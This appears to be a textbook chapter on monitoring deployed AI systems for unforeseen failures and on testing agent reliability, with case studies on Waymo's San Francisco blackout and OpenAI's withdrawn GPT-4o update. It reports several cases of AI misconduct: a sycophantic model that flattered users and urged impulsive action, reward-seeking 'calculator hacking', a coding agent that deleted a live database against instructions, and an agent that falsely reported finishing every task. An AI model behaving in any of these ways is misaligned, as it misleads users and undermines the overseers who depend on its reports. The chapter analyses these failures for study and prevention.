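Whether it is acceptable to withhold alerts at random depends on what the hospital already knows. When nobody knows whether the alerts help, randomising is no worse for patients than launching the alarm everywhere, since false alarms also do harm by taking up nurses' time and leading to unnecessary treatment. Once the evidence shows that alerts halve the rate of deterioration, withholding them from very sick patients to keep a statistic up to date seems wrong. A hospital should therefore decide in advance when a trial will stop. It can also reduce the harm by introducing the alarm to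 wards gradually, in random order. If staff can train only one ward a month, this doesn't withhold the alarm from any ward that could already have had it. The objection hardly applies to a streaming service that sends discounts to subscribers who may leave, because a permanent holdout would lose it only a few customers.

Causal estimates use existing records to work out what would have happened without treatment, so nothing has to be withheld. If the hospital knows that treatment saves half of the flagged patients who would otherwise have deteriorated, it can infer from the 30 who deteriorated anyway that 60 would have done so without treatment. The calculated sensitivity depends on the share that the hospital believes treatment saves. It is 56% if that share is 40%, and 65% if it is 60%.

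The usual way to estimate the effect of treatment is to compare flagged patients who were treated promptly with similar patients who were not. This assumes that the records contain every relevant difference between the two groups, which they often don't. For example, a nurse may respond fastest to the patient who looks worst, and if the records don't capture how the patient looked, treatment can appear useless or even harmful. Doubly robust methods, on which *Beyond the Training Distribution* builds, combine a model of who gets treated with a model of how patients fare. Only one of the two models has to be right, but these methods can't correct for a difference that nobody recorded.

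A more convincing comparison uses patients just below and at the alert threshold. If alerts start at a score of 37, patients who reach 36 and 37 are nearly alike, but only those at 37 set off an alert. A difference in their outcomes is good evidence of the alert's effect, and it can be measured without withholding alerts from anyone. The comparison applies only to patients near the threshold, so it gives little information about the sickest.

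For a hospital alarm, the most defensible plan is probably a silent run before launch, a randomised introduction ward by ward, and then regular comparisons around the threshold. The hospital should also track the total number of patients who deteriorate. In the example, that number falls from 100 to 70 while measured sensitivity drops to 43%. If the alarm had really become worse at recognising sick patients, the number would have gone up or stayed high, provided the ward was still admitting similar patients.

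## Situations that nobody foresaw

Estimates of accuracy describe the kinds of case that appear in a team's records, but a deployed system also encounters cases that don't. An unexpected situation is one that the developers' tests covered barely or not at all, so nobody can be sure how the system will behave in it. Situations can be unexpected to different degrees:

- Rare but listed case: the developers thought of it and planned a response, although they have few examples. Makers of driverless taxis know that traffic lights sometimes lose power.
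- New combination: every part is familiar, but the parts have not occurred together before. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) gives the example of moderate rain, a curved road, dense traffic and sudden braking.
- Unlisted event: nobody had considered anything like it. The "calculator hacking" that OpenAI first saw in GPT-5.1 was probably one.

Engineers often call a single extreme condition an edge case and an unusual combination of conditions a corner case, but many use the terms interchangeably. Combinations are a problem even for careful developers. Ten conditions with five settings each make a list of only 50 entries, but the settings can combine in almost 10 million ways.

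Tests on whole batches can detect a gradual shift, which changes how common things are across many cases, but not a single unexpected case. One strange record among 200 moves the KS statistic by at most 0.005, far too little to set off an alarm. An unexpected case can also occur without any shift in the population. If a condition has always affected one patient in 100,000, the first patient with it to reach the hospital is new to the model.

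### What can be said about the unseen

Suppose an agent completes 10,000 independent trial tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate is θ, the chance of this is (1 − θ)^10,000. Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, derives the "rule of three" by setting this chance to 5%. For small θ, ln(1 − θ) is close to −θ, so 10,000 × θ ≈ −ln(0.05) ≈ 3. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000, or 3/*n* for *n* trials.

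For an agent that handles 30,000 tasks a day, that upper limit allows nine failures a day, but the true rate may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to monitoring medicines, warns that using the rule to classify side effects by frequency can make some of them look more common than they are.

The rule also covers only one kind of failure, which must be named in advance. To cover 100 kinds at once, a team can apply the Bonferroni correction, which raises the limit to about 7.6 in 10,000. But the team must know how many kinds there are, and it can't count kinds that nobody has thought of. Painsky's own formula works however many kinds exist. After 10,000 trials, it gives an upper limit of about 10 in 10,000 on the probability of the most likely unseen kind.

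Observed frequencies alone can't be used to estimate the chance that the next case will be of a new kind, because, as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) points out, they assign all the probability to kinds already in the sample. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed a better estimate while working on the Enigma cipher in the Second World War. They used the fraction of cases in the sample whose kind occurred exactly once. If 10,000 logged cases include 150 kinds of situation that occurred exactly once, the chance that the next case is of a new kind is about 1.5%.

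This works because each logged case can be treated as if it came after the other 9,999. In 150 cases, none of the others is of the same kind, so each of these would have been new to someone who had seen only the rest. The next case should therefore have about a 1.5% chance of being new.

The estimate depends on what counts as a kind. If the log records only "dark traffic light", two such lights are the same kind. If it also records the street, the weather and the minute, almost every case is unique and the estimate approaches 100%. The estimate also doesn't show whether the new cases will be harmful. Both the rule of three and the Good–Turing estimate assume that cases arrive independently from the same source. A power cut breaks that assumption because it produces thousands of unusual cases in one afternoon, all from a single cause.

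### Blind-spot mass

One earlier example may not be enough for a model to handle a situation well. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the Good–Turing idea to situations that are rare in the data as well as those that are missing. If *P*(*x*) is the probability of situation *x* in use, and *N*(*x*) is how often it occurs in the data, the blind-spot mass at threshold τ is

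*B*(τ) = the sum of *P*(*x*) over all situations with *N*(*x*) < τ.

At τ = 1, the blind-spot mass is the probability that the next case is of a new kind, which Good and Turing estimated. At τ = 5, it is the share of future cases that belong to kinds with fewer than five examples. A model's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracy on blind-spot cases and on all other cases, weighted by their shares. If the blind-spot mass is 20%, and the model is right in 60% of the blind-spot cases and 95% of the others, its overall accuracy is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 95% = 88%. Even a perfect score on the well-covered cases would raise this only to 92%.

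The researchers calculated the blind-spot mass for 1,674 short recordings from wrist sensors, covering 12 activities such as walking, climbing stairs and falling. They also used a public set of 1,533 sensor recordings from two people, and 275 hospital admissions sorted by main diagnosis. At τ = 5, the blind-spot mass was 94.9% for both the wrist recordings and the hospital admissions. They conclude that poor coverage is a general property of deployed machine learning.

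The figures don't support such a broad conclusion. The wrist-sensor result comes from dividing the recordings finely by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. If each of the 12 activities counts as one situation, at most 48 recordings, or fewer than 3%, can belong to a situation with fewer than five examples. The same data can therefore give 95% or less than 3%, depending on how finely the researchers divide them. The hospital figure means that only about 14 of the 275 admissions shared a diagnosis code with at least four others, which is unsurprising in such a small sample.

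The calculations also leave out the Good–Turing step. Pal and colleagues used observed frequencies for *P*(*x*), which gives situations missing from the data a probability of zero, so at τ = 1 their method would always give a blind-spot mass of zero. The measure is more useful for ranking known gaps. With τ set at 150, for example, falls count as under-supported but walking does not. That is a good reason to record more falls before selling a fall detector.

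### Detectors for a single unfamiliar input

Another approach is to check each input as it arrives and flag any that look different from the training data. This is called out-of-distribution detection, and most methods use the deployed classifier itself. Confidence-based detectors flag an input when the classifier gives its answer a low confidence score. Feature-based detectors flag an input when the internal numbers the classifier calculates just before its answer are far from those it produced for the training data.

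Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither approach can be reliable. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns whatever separates cats from dogs. If a photograph of an aeroplane shares some of the features that distinguish dogs, the classifier may confidently label it "dog", because its training did not require it to learn what separates animals from aeroplanes.

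In one experiment, researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and a feature-based detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. They also tested confidence-based detectors on 14 larger models. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detectors accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. *CORE* (2026) describes the same weakness, that confidence-based methods miss any unfamiliar input that gets a confident answer.

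These detectors also flag familiar inputs. A photograph of a desk may contain a keyboard, a cup and a lamp, so the classifier splits its probability among several labels, even though the training data contained many such photographs. Because familiar inputs are much more common than unfamiliar ones, these false flags can outnumber the correct ones. Suppose 1.5% of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 40% of them while flagging 5% of the rest. It raises 60 correct flags and about 493 false ones, so only about 11% of its flags are correct.

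Li and colleagues examined the usual remedies:

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Train the classifier to be unsure about a set of unusual images | Better detection of most new kinds of object, but accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10% |
| Add an "anything else" class, trained on cups and skyscrapers | Recognised bottles and cans as "anything else", but not hamsters and mice |
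| Measure the model's uncertainty about what it has learned, for example by comparing several models | This uncertainty shrinks as training data grow, so detection gets worse |
| Use much larger models and more data | Better detection, but even the largest model tested could not separate some new images from familiar ones |

The tests concentrate on new kinds of object that resemble familiar ones, which are the hardest to detect. A detector can still be useful for inputs very different from the training data, such as an X-ray of the wrong body part. But it examines one input at a time, so it can miss a situation in which each input is familiar and only the number of them is new. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, encountered such a situation.

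### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars were already designed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. Sometimes, however, a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for an answer.

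Filings to the state regulator by Waymo (2026) and the city, in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), give the following sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | First traffic lights fail, and the cars cope |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car out of the way |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation climb well above normal, and answers slow down |
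| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking a fire engine, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about the cars |

A dark traffic light was a rare but listed case, but Waymo hadn't prepared for many dark lights at once with a large fleet and a limited number of remote staff. Suppose 800 cars each need help 1% of the time. On average, eight need it at once, and if their problems are independent, more than 20 will do so only about 0.01% of the time, so a staff of 20 would almost always be enough. But in a large power cut the problems share a cause. If each car now needs help 10% of the time, an average of 80 cars compete for those 20 people, and the cars in the queue stand still at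 intersections and add to the congestion. Waymo explained that it had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. That experience was poor evidence of how they would work in a larger outage with a larger fleet.

Waymo counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. It notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused stops with cars. SFCTA also reports at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car.

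SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline and spent more than two and a half hours on them, mostly on hold. SFMTA admits it can't cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. It also thinks its count is too low, because staff were too busy to write everything down.

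Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so cars there have more information and ask for help less often. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company apologised and described more training for its hotline staff. It declined to say how many remote staff it has for each car or how long stalled cars had blocked traffic.

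The changes addressed the last emergency more than emergencies in general. *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) describes how dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after the fireworks on July 4, 2026, and some ran out of power and needed towing. In November, California barred the company from freeways after its cars repeatedly entered construction zones despite earlier fixes (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Days later, Waymo issued two recalls, which *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) attributes to closed freeway lanes and to places where people direct traffic by hand. Neither problem was unforeseen by then, because police had directed traffic by hand during the December power cut and Waymo had already tried to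 fix the failures in construction zones.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o failed in a less visible way. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

Before release, the model generally did well on fixed sets of test questions, including those about behaviour. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of other users. The only warning came from expert testers who talk to each new model. Some of them felt that its behaviour was "slightly" off, although they didn't identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI had to choose between the test results and the testers' unease, and it released the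 update.

The failure came from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI had altered how the model used user feedback, memory and newer data. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

The A/B test was badly suited to catching sycophancy, because a model trained partly to earn approval tends to do well on a test that measures approval, whether or not its answers are good for people. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

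Flattery was also a known risk. OpenAI had discussed it, its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it, and its researchers were studying related problems. But its release checks didn't include a test for it.

Monitoring after release worked much faster. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so the problem reached a great many people even in a few days.

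OpenAI has since promised to test for flattery, to let behaviour problems block a release, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. These changes are sensible, but one correct warning doesn't show that testers are usually right. To learn how much weight to give their warnings, OpenAI would have to count how often testers felt the same unease about updates that turned out well.

### Can anyone monitor for the unforeseen?

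A sceptic can argue that monitoring for unforeseen events is impossible by definition. Somebody has to choose a monitor's signal, baseline and threshold in advance, and choosing a signal means having some failure in mind. OpenAI's release checks did not measure flattery, so no threshold could have helped.

A team can monitor for symptoms without predicting their cause. Very different failures can lead people to override a system more often, complain about it or report near misses. A team can also run a second model on the same inputs and count how often the two disagree. During the power cut in San Francisco, an alarm on the total number of requests for remote help could have sounded at about 5 pm, even if nobody had foreseen a power cut. An alarm on public reports would also have worked, but probably later, since most of them came after Waymo had suspended its service. If six reports a day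 is normal, 13 or more would occur by chance on less than 1% of days, and the city received 42.

Near misses can give a much earlier warning. SFMTA describes an emergency in June 2025, six months before the power cut, when dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone but got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message. The incident showed that the hotline could fail when the city needed it.

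By this standard, Waymo's new alert is too narrow. It counts requests about dark traffic lights, so it would probably miss a surge caused by fireworks or flooding. An alert on all requests would cover more situations that nobody has listed. It would also give more false alarms, and staff would need longer to find the cause.

Monitoring symptoms also has limits. People may not complain about a failure. The first users of the GPT-4o update liked it, and missed sepsis cases rarely lead to complaints. Two models with similar training may agree on the same wrong answer, so comparing them won't reveal the error. As with any monitoring, the signal comes too late if the first failure is catastrophic. Monitoring symptoms therefore works for failures that people notice and can still limit, which include most everyday ones. For the rest, a team has to rely on precautions that don't require recognising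 the event, such as releasing an update to a few users first.

Noticing a problem quickly also helps less if the team can't do anything useful about it. OpenAI could restore a previously deployed version of its model, while Waymo had to get hundreds of cars off congested streets.

### When a fallback does harm

Graceful degradation means that when something goes wrong, a system drops some functions and keeps the most important ones. A fallback is the simpler behaviour it switches to. If a hospital's laboratory feed breaks, for example, a sepsis model could calculate a cruder score from temperature and pulse and label it as less reliable. If those readings fail too, it could show no score, and nurses would return to checking patients themselves. The worst option would be to keep showing the last score as if it were current.

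A fallback is safe only under certain conditions, and several of them did not hold during the power cut. Waiting for confirmation works only if remote staff have time to answer and the car has a working connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, and warned that hundreds of frozen cars could cause obstructions after an earthquake, flood or fire. When remote help failed, the next fallback was for police officers and firefighters to move the cars, while the fire department was receiving 58% more calls than usual. At the March hearing, city officials and Waymo agreed that the company relied too much on police and firefighters.

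The number of systems that fall back at the same time also matters. One car waiting two minutes at an intersection is a nuisance, but dozens can block an ambulance, even though each car is doing what its designers intended. A hospital group would have a similar problem if all its alarms switched off at once, because every ward would have to check patients by hand with no extra staff.

False alarms add to the disruption that fallbacks cause. If a car stopped every time the detector described earlier raised a flag, about nine in ten stops would be unnecessary. Frequent false alarms are acceptable if the fallback is barely noticeable, such as driving more slowly, but not if it blocks a street.

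Letting the cars keep going would also have carried a risk. A car that misjudges a dark intersection could kill someone, which is usually worse than a delay, though not necessarily when the delayed vehicle is an ambulance. By reducing the number of confirmation requests in a blackout, Waymo accepted a somewhat higher risk of collisions in return for a lower risk of delays. To find out whether that was a good trade, it would need to count collisions and near misses at dark traffic lights as well as stalled cars.

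San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the size of a fleet, and exercises with city agencies to test them. It argues that companies can plan for widespread power cuts and earthquakes, which will happen whether or not companies call them "edge cases". The state has moved some way in this direction. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), commission staff asked Waymo in May 2026 to describe its procedures for major disruptions, and they approved the company's expansion in August. An exercise provides stronger evidence than a written procedure because it can measure how long a company takes to clear a street when half its fleet stops and the phone lines are busy. Organisers can run one without predicting what will cause the next emergency.

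## Testing reliability under repeated runs and changed conditions

Most of an agent's work is routine, so it matters whether an agent that completed a task today would complete it again tomorrow, or after the user had worded the request differently. Average accuracy doesn't measure this. Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks many times, and both succeed in 80% of their attempts. The first always solves the same eight tasks and never solves the other two, while the second has an 80% chance of solving any task on any attempt. A company can give the first agent the eight tasks it can do and leave the other two to staff, but the second agent might fail at any task on any day.

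*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures repeated-run success, or pass^k, which is the share of tasks that an agent solves in all of *k* attempts. This distinguishes between agents with the same average success rate. An agent that always solves 80% of tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^5 of 80%, while one that has an independent 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt has a pass^5 of 0.8⁵, or 33%. Even an agent that succeeds at a task five times in a row could have a true failure rate of up to 45% on that task, at 95% confidence.

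### Four dimensions of reliability

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that this definition doesn't yet suit agents. People disagree about what counts as a failure, nobody can list all the tasks an agent will meet, and the conditions keep changing. The researchers instead measure four kinds of behaviour that industries such as aviation and nuclear power also track:

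- Consistency: does the agent get the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task?
- Robustness: does it still succeed when tools fail, data formats change or users reword their requests?
- Predictability: does its stated confidence indicate when it is likely to be wrong?
- Safety: how often does it break rules, and how much harm does this do?

The main measure of consistency is outcome consistency. If *p* is the share of runs in which the agent solves a task, the task's score is (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The steady agent scores 1, and the erratic agent scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

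An earlier version of the formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's scores, credits four readers with noticing the mistake. The corrected formula describes the observed runs accurately, but with few runs it overstates an agent's underlying consistency. Over five runs, the erratic agent would score 0.49 on average, and an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 instead of 0.

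Robustness compares accuracy before and after a change:

robustness = min(accuracy under changed conditions / original accuracy, 1).

An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.90. The researchers calculate this score separately for tool faults, changes in the environment and reworded requests, and average the results. Because the formula compares averages, an agent that solves eight tasks with the original wording and a different eight with the new wording gets a perfect score.

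The predictability score is based on the agent's confidence, which it rates from 0 to 100% after each task. The score is 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is well calibrated and scores 0.84, but its ratings don't help anyone decide which answers to check. The study therefore also reports discrimination, which is the AUROC of the confidence ratings.

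The safety score is 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations). According to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page, the 2024 model broke a rule in 64% of customer-service tasks, with an average severity of 0.70, so its safety score is 1 − 0.64 × 0.70 = 0.55.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide the risk from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%. The safety score has the same problem because it is also an average. An agent that does maximum harm in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits minor violations, with a severity of 0.25, in 4% of tasks. A team that worries about catastrophes therefore has to count severe violations directly.

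These scores mean little unless they are read together with accuracy. Claude 3 Haiku solved only 20.5% of the customer-service tasks, but its outcome consistency was 0.76 and its robustness 0.98, because it failed mostly the same tasks regardless of the conditions.

### Fifteen models over 24 months

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent deals with a simulated airline customer and succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. Researchers had previously found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used the other 26.

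Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the models' randomness to zero where they could, although this doesn't remove small numerical differences between runs. They also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users, and they changed details such as date formats and field names. In a separate test, they injected faults into tool calls with a probability of 0.2. GPT-4o judged the violations.

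Princeton gives these scores across both benchmarks:

| Score | Lowest agent | Highest agent | Agents at 0.95 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0 of 15 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0 of 15 |
| Robustness to faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 12 of 15 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.82 | 1.00 | 9 of 15 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 | 2 of 15 |

Accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Over the 24 months of releases, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The researchers suggest that consistent behaviour is easier in τ-bench's structured setting than on the open web.

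Accuracy and reliability are measured on different scales, so comparing the size of their gains proves little. But the gains in reliability may be smaller than they look. About three quarters of the difference between the lowest and highest overall reliability scores comes from predictability, which partly reflects accuracy. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so it would seem more predictable just by solving more tasks.

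Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. They also found that agents usually took similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Accuracy may explain part of the difference between larger and smaller models, though, because an agent with average accuracy *a* can't have an outcome consistency below (2*a* − 1)². This minimum is 0.44 for the weakest agent, which had an accuracy of 16.7%. It is practically 0 for the agent with the lowest outcome consistency in the table (0.55), which had an accuracy of 50.3%.

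The newest models in the study, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, are noticeably more accurate than their predecessors, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists 79.5% accuracy and 0.84 consistency on one benchmark, apparently τ-bench, and 62.8% and 0.61 on the other. According to the tracker in late November 2026, these four were still the latest models included and the team had not yet evaluated Claude Opus 4.8, so the trend may not hold for later releases.

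### How hard the tests were

The high scores for handling faults are less impressive than the 20% fault rate suggests, because most faults never reach the agent. In the study's pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three retries fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of cases, so only about 2% of calls return a fault to the agent. An agent that makes ten calls per task would encounter no faults in about four out of five tasks.

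Also, about 90% of the injected faults were explicit errors, such as a timeout or a refused connection. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites work by Kraishan in which agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors. A tool that returns last week's price is therefore probably a harder test than one that times out.

The evidence for sensitivity to rewording is stronger, since every paraphrase reached the agent. Several models were more sensitive on GAIA than on τ-bench, perhaps because a slightly misread question can start a different web search, whereas a misread airline request still leads to one of a few possible actions. But the τ-bench sample has only 26 tasks. An agent with 80% accuracy solves about 21 of them, so a robustness score of 0.90 means it solved about two fewer when the tasks were reworded.

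Faults in the test can also look like faults in the agent. When Princeton researchers checked the software that connects models to their tools in GAIA, they found that a missing component had made agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. Those failures would have counted as perfectly consistent. They also found that agents could reach the correct answers in a file stored beside the task or on websites that host copies of GAIA. The final results come from a repaired version.

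Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The study used only two benchmarks, which represent few of the tasks that agents do, and only one set of connecting software for each. A language model judged safety. Other researchers could reasonably choose different measures or weights. Setting randomness to zero may make agents look more reliable than they are in use, because the most accurate settings sometimes include some randomness.

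### Capability and the value of consistency

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate testing because only perfect accuracy guarantees it, and current agents aren't perfectly accurate on realistic tasks. The case for separate testing does weaken as accuracy rises, since the minimum outcome consistency is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. But accuracy sets no minimum for robustness. An agent that solves 99% of tasks as its testers worded them could still fail half of them when customers word them differently.

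Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that gives the same ideas every time is of little use, and an agent that tries different routes may find a better one. The researchers agree and suggest that teams leave out or reweight any dimension that conflicts with their purpose.

Consistency matters less when someone can easily check the results. If a programmer has good automatic tests, the erratic agent can retry each task until its code passes. Within five attempts it will solve 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%, of the tasks, while the steady agent remains at 80%. But an agent that issues refunds without review gets only one attempt, and two customers in the same position may get different decisions. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter requirements for agents whose actions take effect without human approval. The coding assistant from the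 software company Replit showed the danger when it deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

A single reliability score is a poor basis for deciding whether to deploy an agent, because the importance of each dimension depends on the use. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes keeping the measures separate and setting a minimum for each before the test runs begin. Setting the minimums in advance stops a team from choosing them to fit the results. The paper also proposes more runs where results vary or mistakes would be costly.

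### Testing across places and periods

Repeated runs of a fixed test don't show whether a system will work at another site or in a later year. Two well-known benchmarks test this for predictive models. WILDS, from 2021, groups real data by source, such as the hospital that supplied a tissue slide, and tests models on sources not in their training data. Wild-Time, from 2022, sorts data by date and tests models on later periods, much as Guo and colleagues did with sepsis records.

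Agents also act on websites and tools, so testing them across periods requires working copies of different versions. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *TimeWarp*, built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions that imitate web design from different eras. The tasks and the underlying data stayed the same. People solved about 97% of the tasks. The researchers tested only small open models, which did much worse. One of them, Qwen-3 4B, read the pages as text and had these success rates:

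| Training on these websites | Oldest design | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Modern | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 18% | 19% | 21% | 19% | 23% |
| Oldest design only | 23% | 19% | 17% | 15% | 10% | 13% |
| First five designs | 32% | 30% | 32% | 31% | 31% | 30% |

Training on the oldest design hardly improved the model's success on that design and halved it on the modern one. Training on five designs improved its success on every design, including the minimal one, which was not in the training data. Success varied more across designs for models that relied on screenshots. With labelled screenshots, the success rate of a related model, Qwen-3 VL 8B, ranged from 3% to 21% across the designs, compared with 20% to 28% when it read the pages' code. Larger commercial models may be less affected, but a company that trains an agent on its current website risks a similar drop in success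 when it redesigns the site.

An agent's memories of an old interface can hurt its performance on a new one, even when the new interface isn't harder. In *SKILL.nb*, El Hattami, Chapados and Pal (2026) ran 180 tasks on versions 15, 16 and 18 of GitLab, a website for managing software projects. Agents that started without memories did better on the newer versions. But when agents used memories built up on version 15 to do tasks on version 18, one agent's success rate was 34%, compared with 49% without the memories, and another's was 39%, compared with 50%. The memories seem to have included details of page layout that were no longer correct.

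The researchers' own system, SKILL.nb, did about equally well with and without its old memories (62% and 61%). It checks whether each stored step still works and, if not, falls back on a written description of the step's purpose. The researchers also ran agents through five rounds of tasks, with new wording and a new order each time. SKILL.nb's success rate rose by 2 points, while the other systems' rates fell by 5 to 7 points. An agent that keeps memories can therefore get worse even if the model and the website stay the same.

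### Changing tools

Agents often reach outside services through MCP (Model Context Protocol) servers, which offer tools, such as a train timetable, in a standard form. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked such servers every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. They also found that, across 515 servers with published version histories, developers had changed or withdrawn 54.6% of the original tools by the latest version.

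To measure the effect on agents, the researchers had a language model make similar changes to 123 servers and gave 12 models the same 201 tasks with the old and new tools. Performance fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Added or altered tools caused most of the decline, while removing tools or settings that a task didn't need had little effect. Simulated updates are only a substitute for real ones, but old versions of real servers often no longer run.

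These losses seem to conflict with the Princeton study's high scores for changed formats, probably because the tests made different kinds of changes. Rabanser and colleagues renamed fields and reformatted dates but left each tool's function unchanged, and they acknowledge that they didn't test changes such as new versions of a tool. A high score for robustness to the environment therefore applies only to the kinds of change tested.

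Changing one thing at a time helps show which change causes a failure. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) provides websites on which testers can replace a single control, for example a pop-up calendar with a box for typing the date. The task and the condition for success stay the same, so a difference in success rates measures sensitivity to that control. Emelyanov and colleagues have not yet published separate results for the altered versions.

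### Rerunning the tests after deployment

A team can monitor a system in use by repeating reliability tests on it. Rabanser and colleagues recommend doing this at regular intervals, with an alert when a score changes by more than chance would explain. For example, a company could write 100 tasks typical of its customers' requests, run each one five times before launch, and record the results along with the versions of the model, instructions and tools. It could then repeat the runs every month and after each update.

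The company can compare the results task by task. Suppose the agent solved 60 tasks in all five runs before launch. A month later, it fails at least one run on eight of those tasks but solves three others in all five, for a total of 55. If nothing had changed, a task would be equally likely to move in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as eight to three would occur about 23% of the time. If 14 tasks had got worse and three better, the probability would be about 1%, and the company should investigate. This is McNemar's test, one of two that *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* uses. The other, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, compares the number of successes on each task, so it can also detect a fall from four successes to two. False alarms accumulate when the test is repeated each month, so the company needs a stricter threshold or a sequential method.

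To find the cause of a decline, the company can keep a frozen copy of its websites and tools, and run the tests there as well as on test accounts in the live versions:

| Where success falls | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Frozen copy and live version | The model, its instructions or its connecting software has changed |
| Live version only | A website or tool has changed |
| Only when the agent keeps its memories | The memories are out of date or wrong |

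The company shouldn't rely on the agent's own reports of success. One agent that Emelyanov and colleagues tested reported finishing every task, but the websites' logs confirmed only 59%. Their tests check the logs for the required events, such as a booking for the right date. The software also moves all of a task's dates forward together so that old booking tasks don't fail just because their dates have passed.

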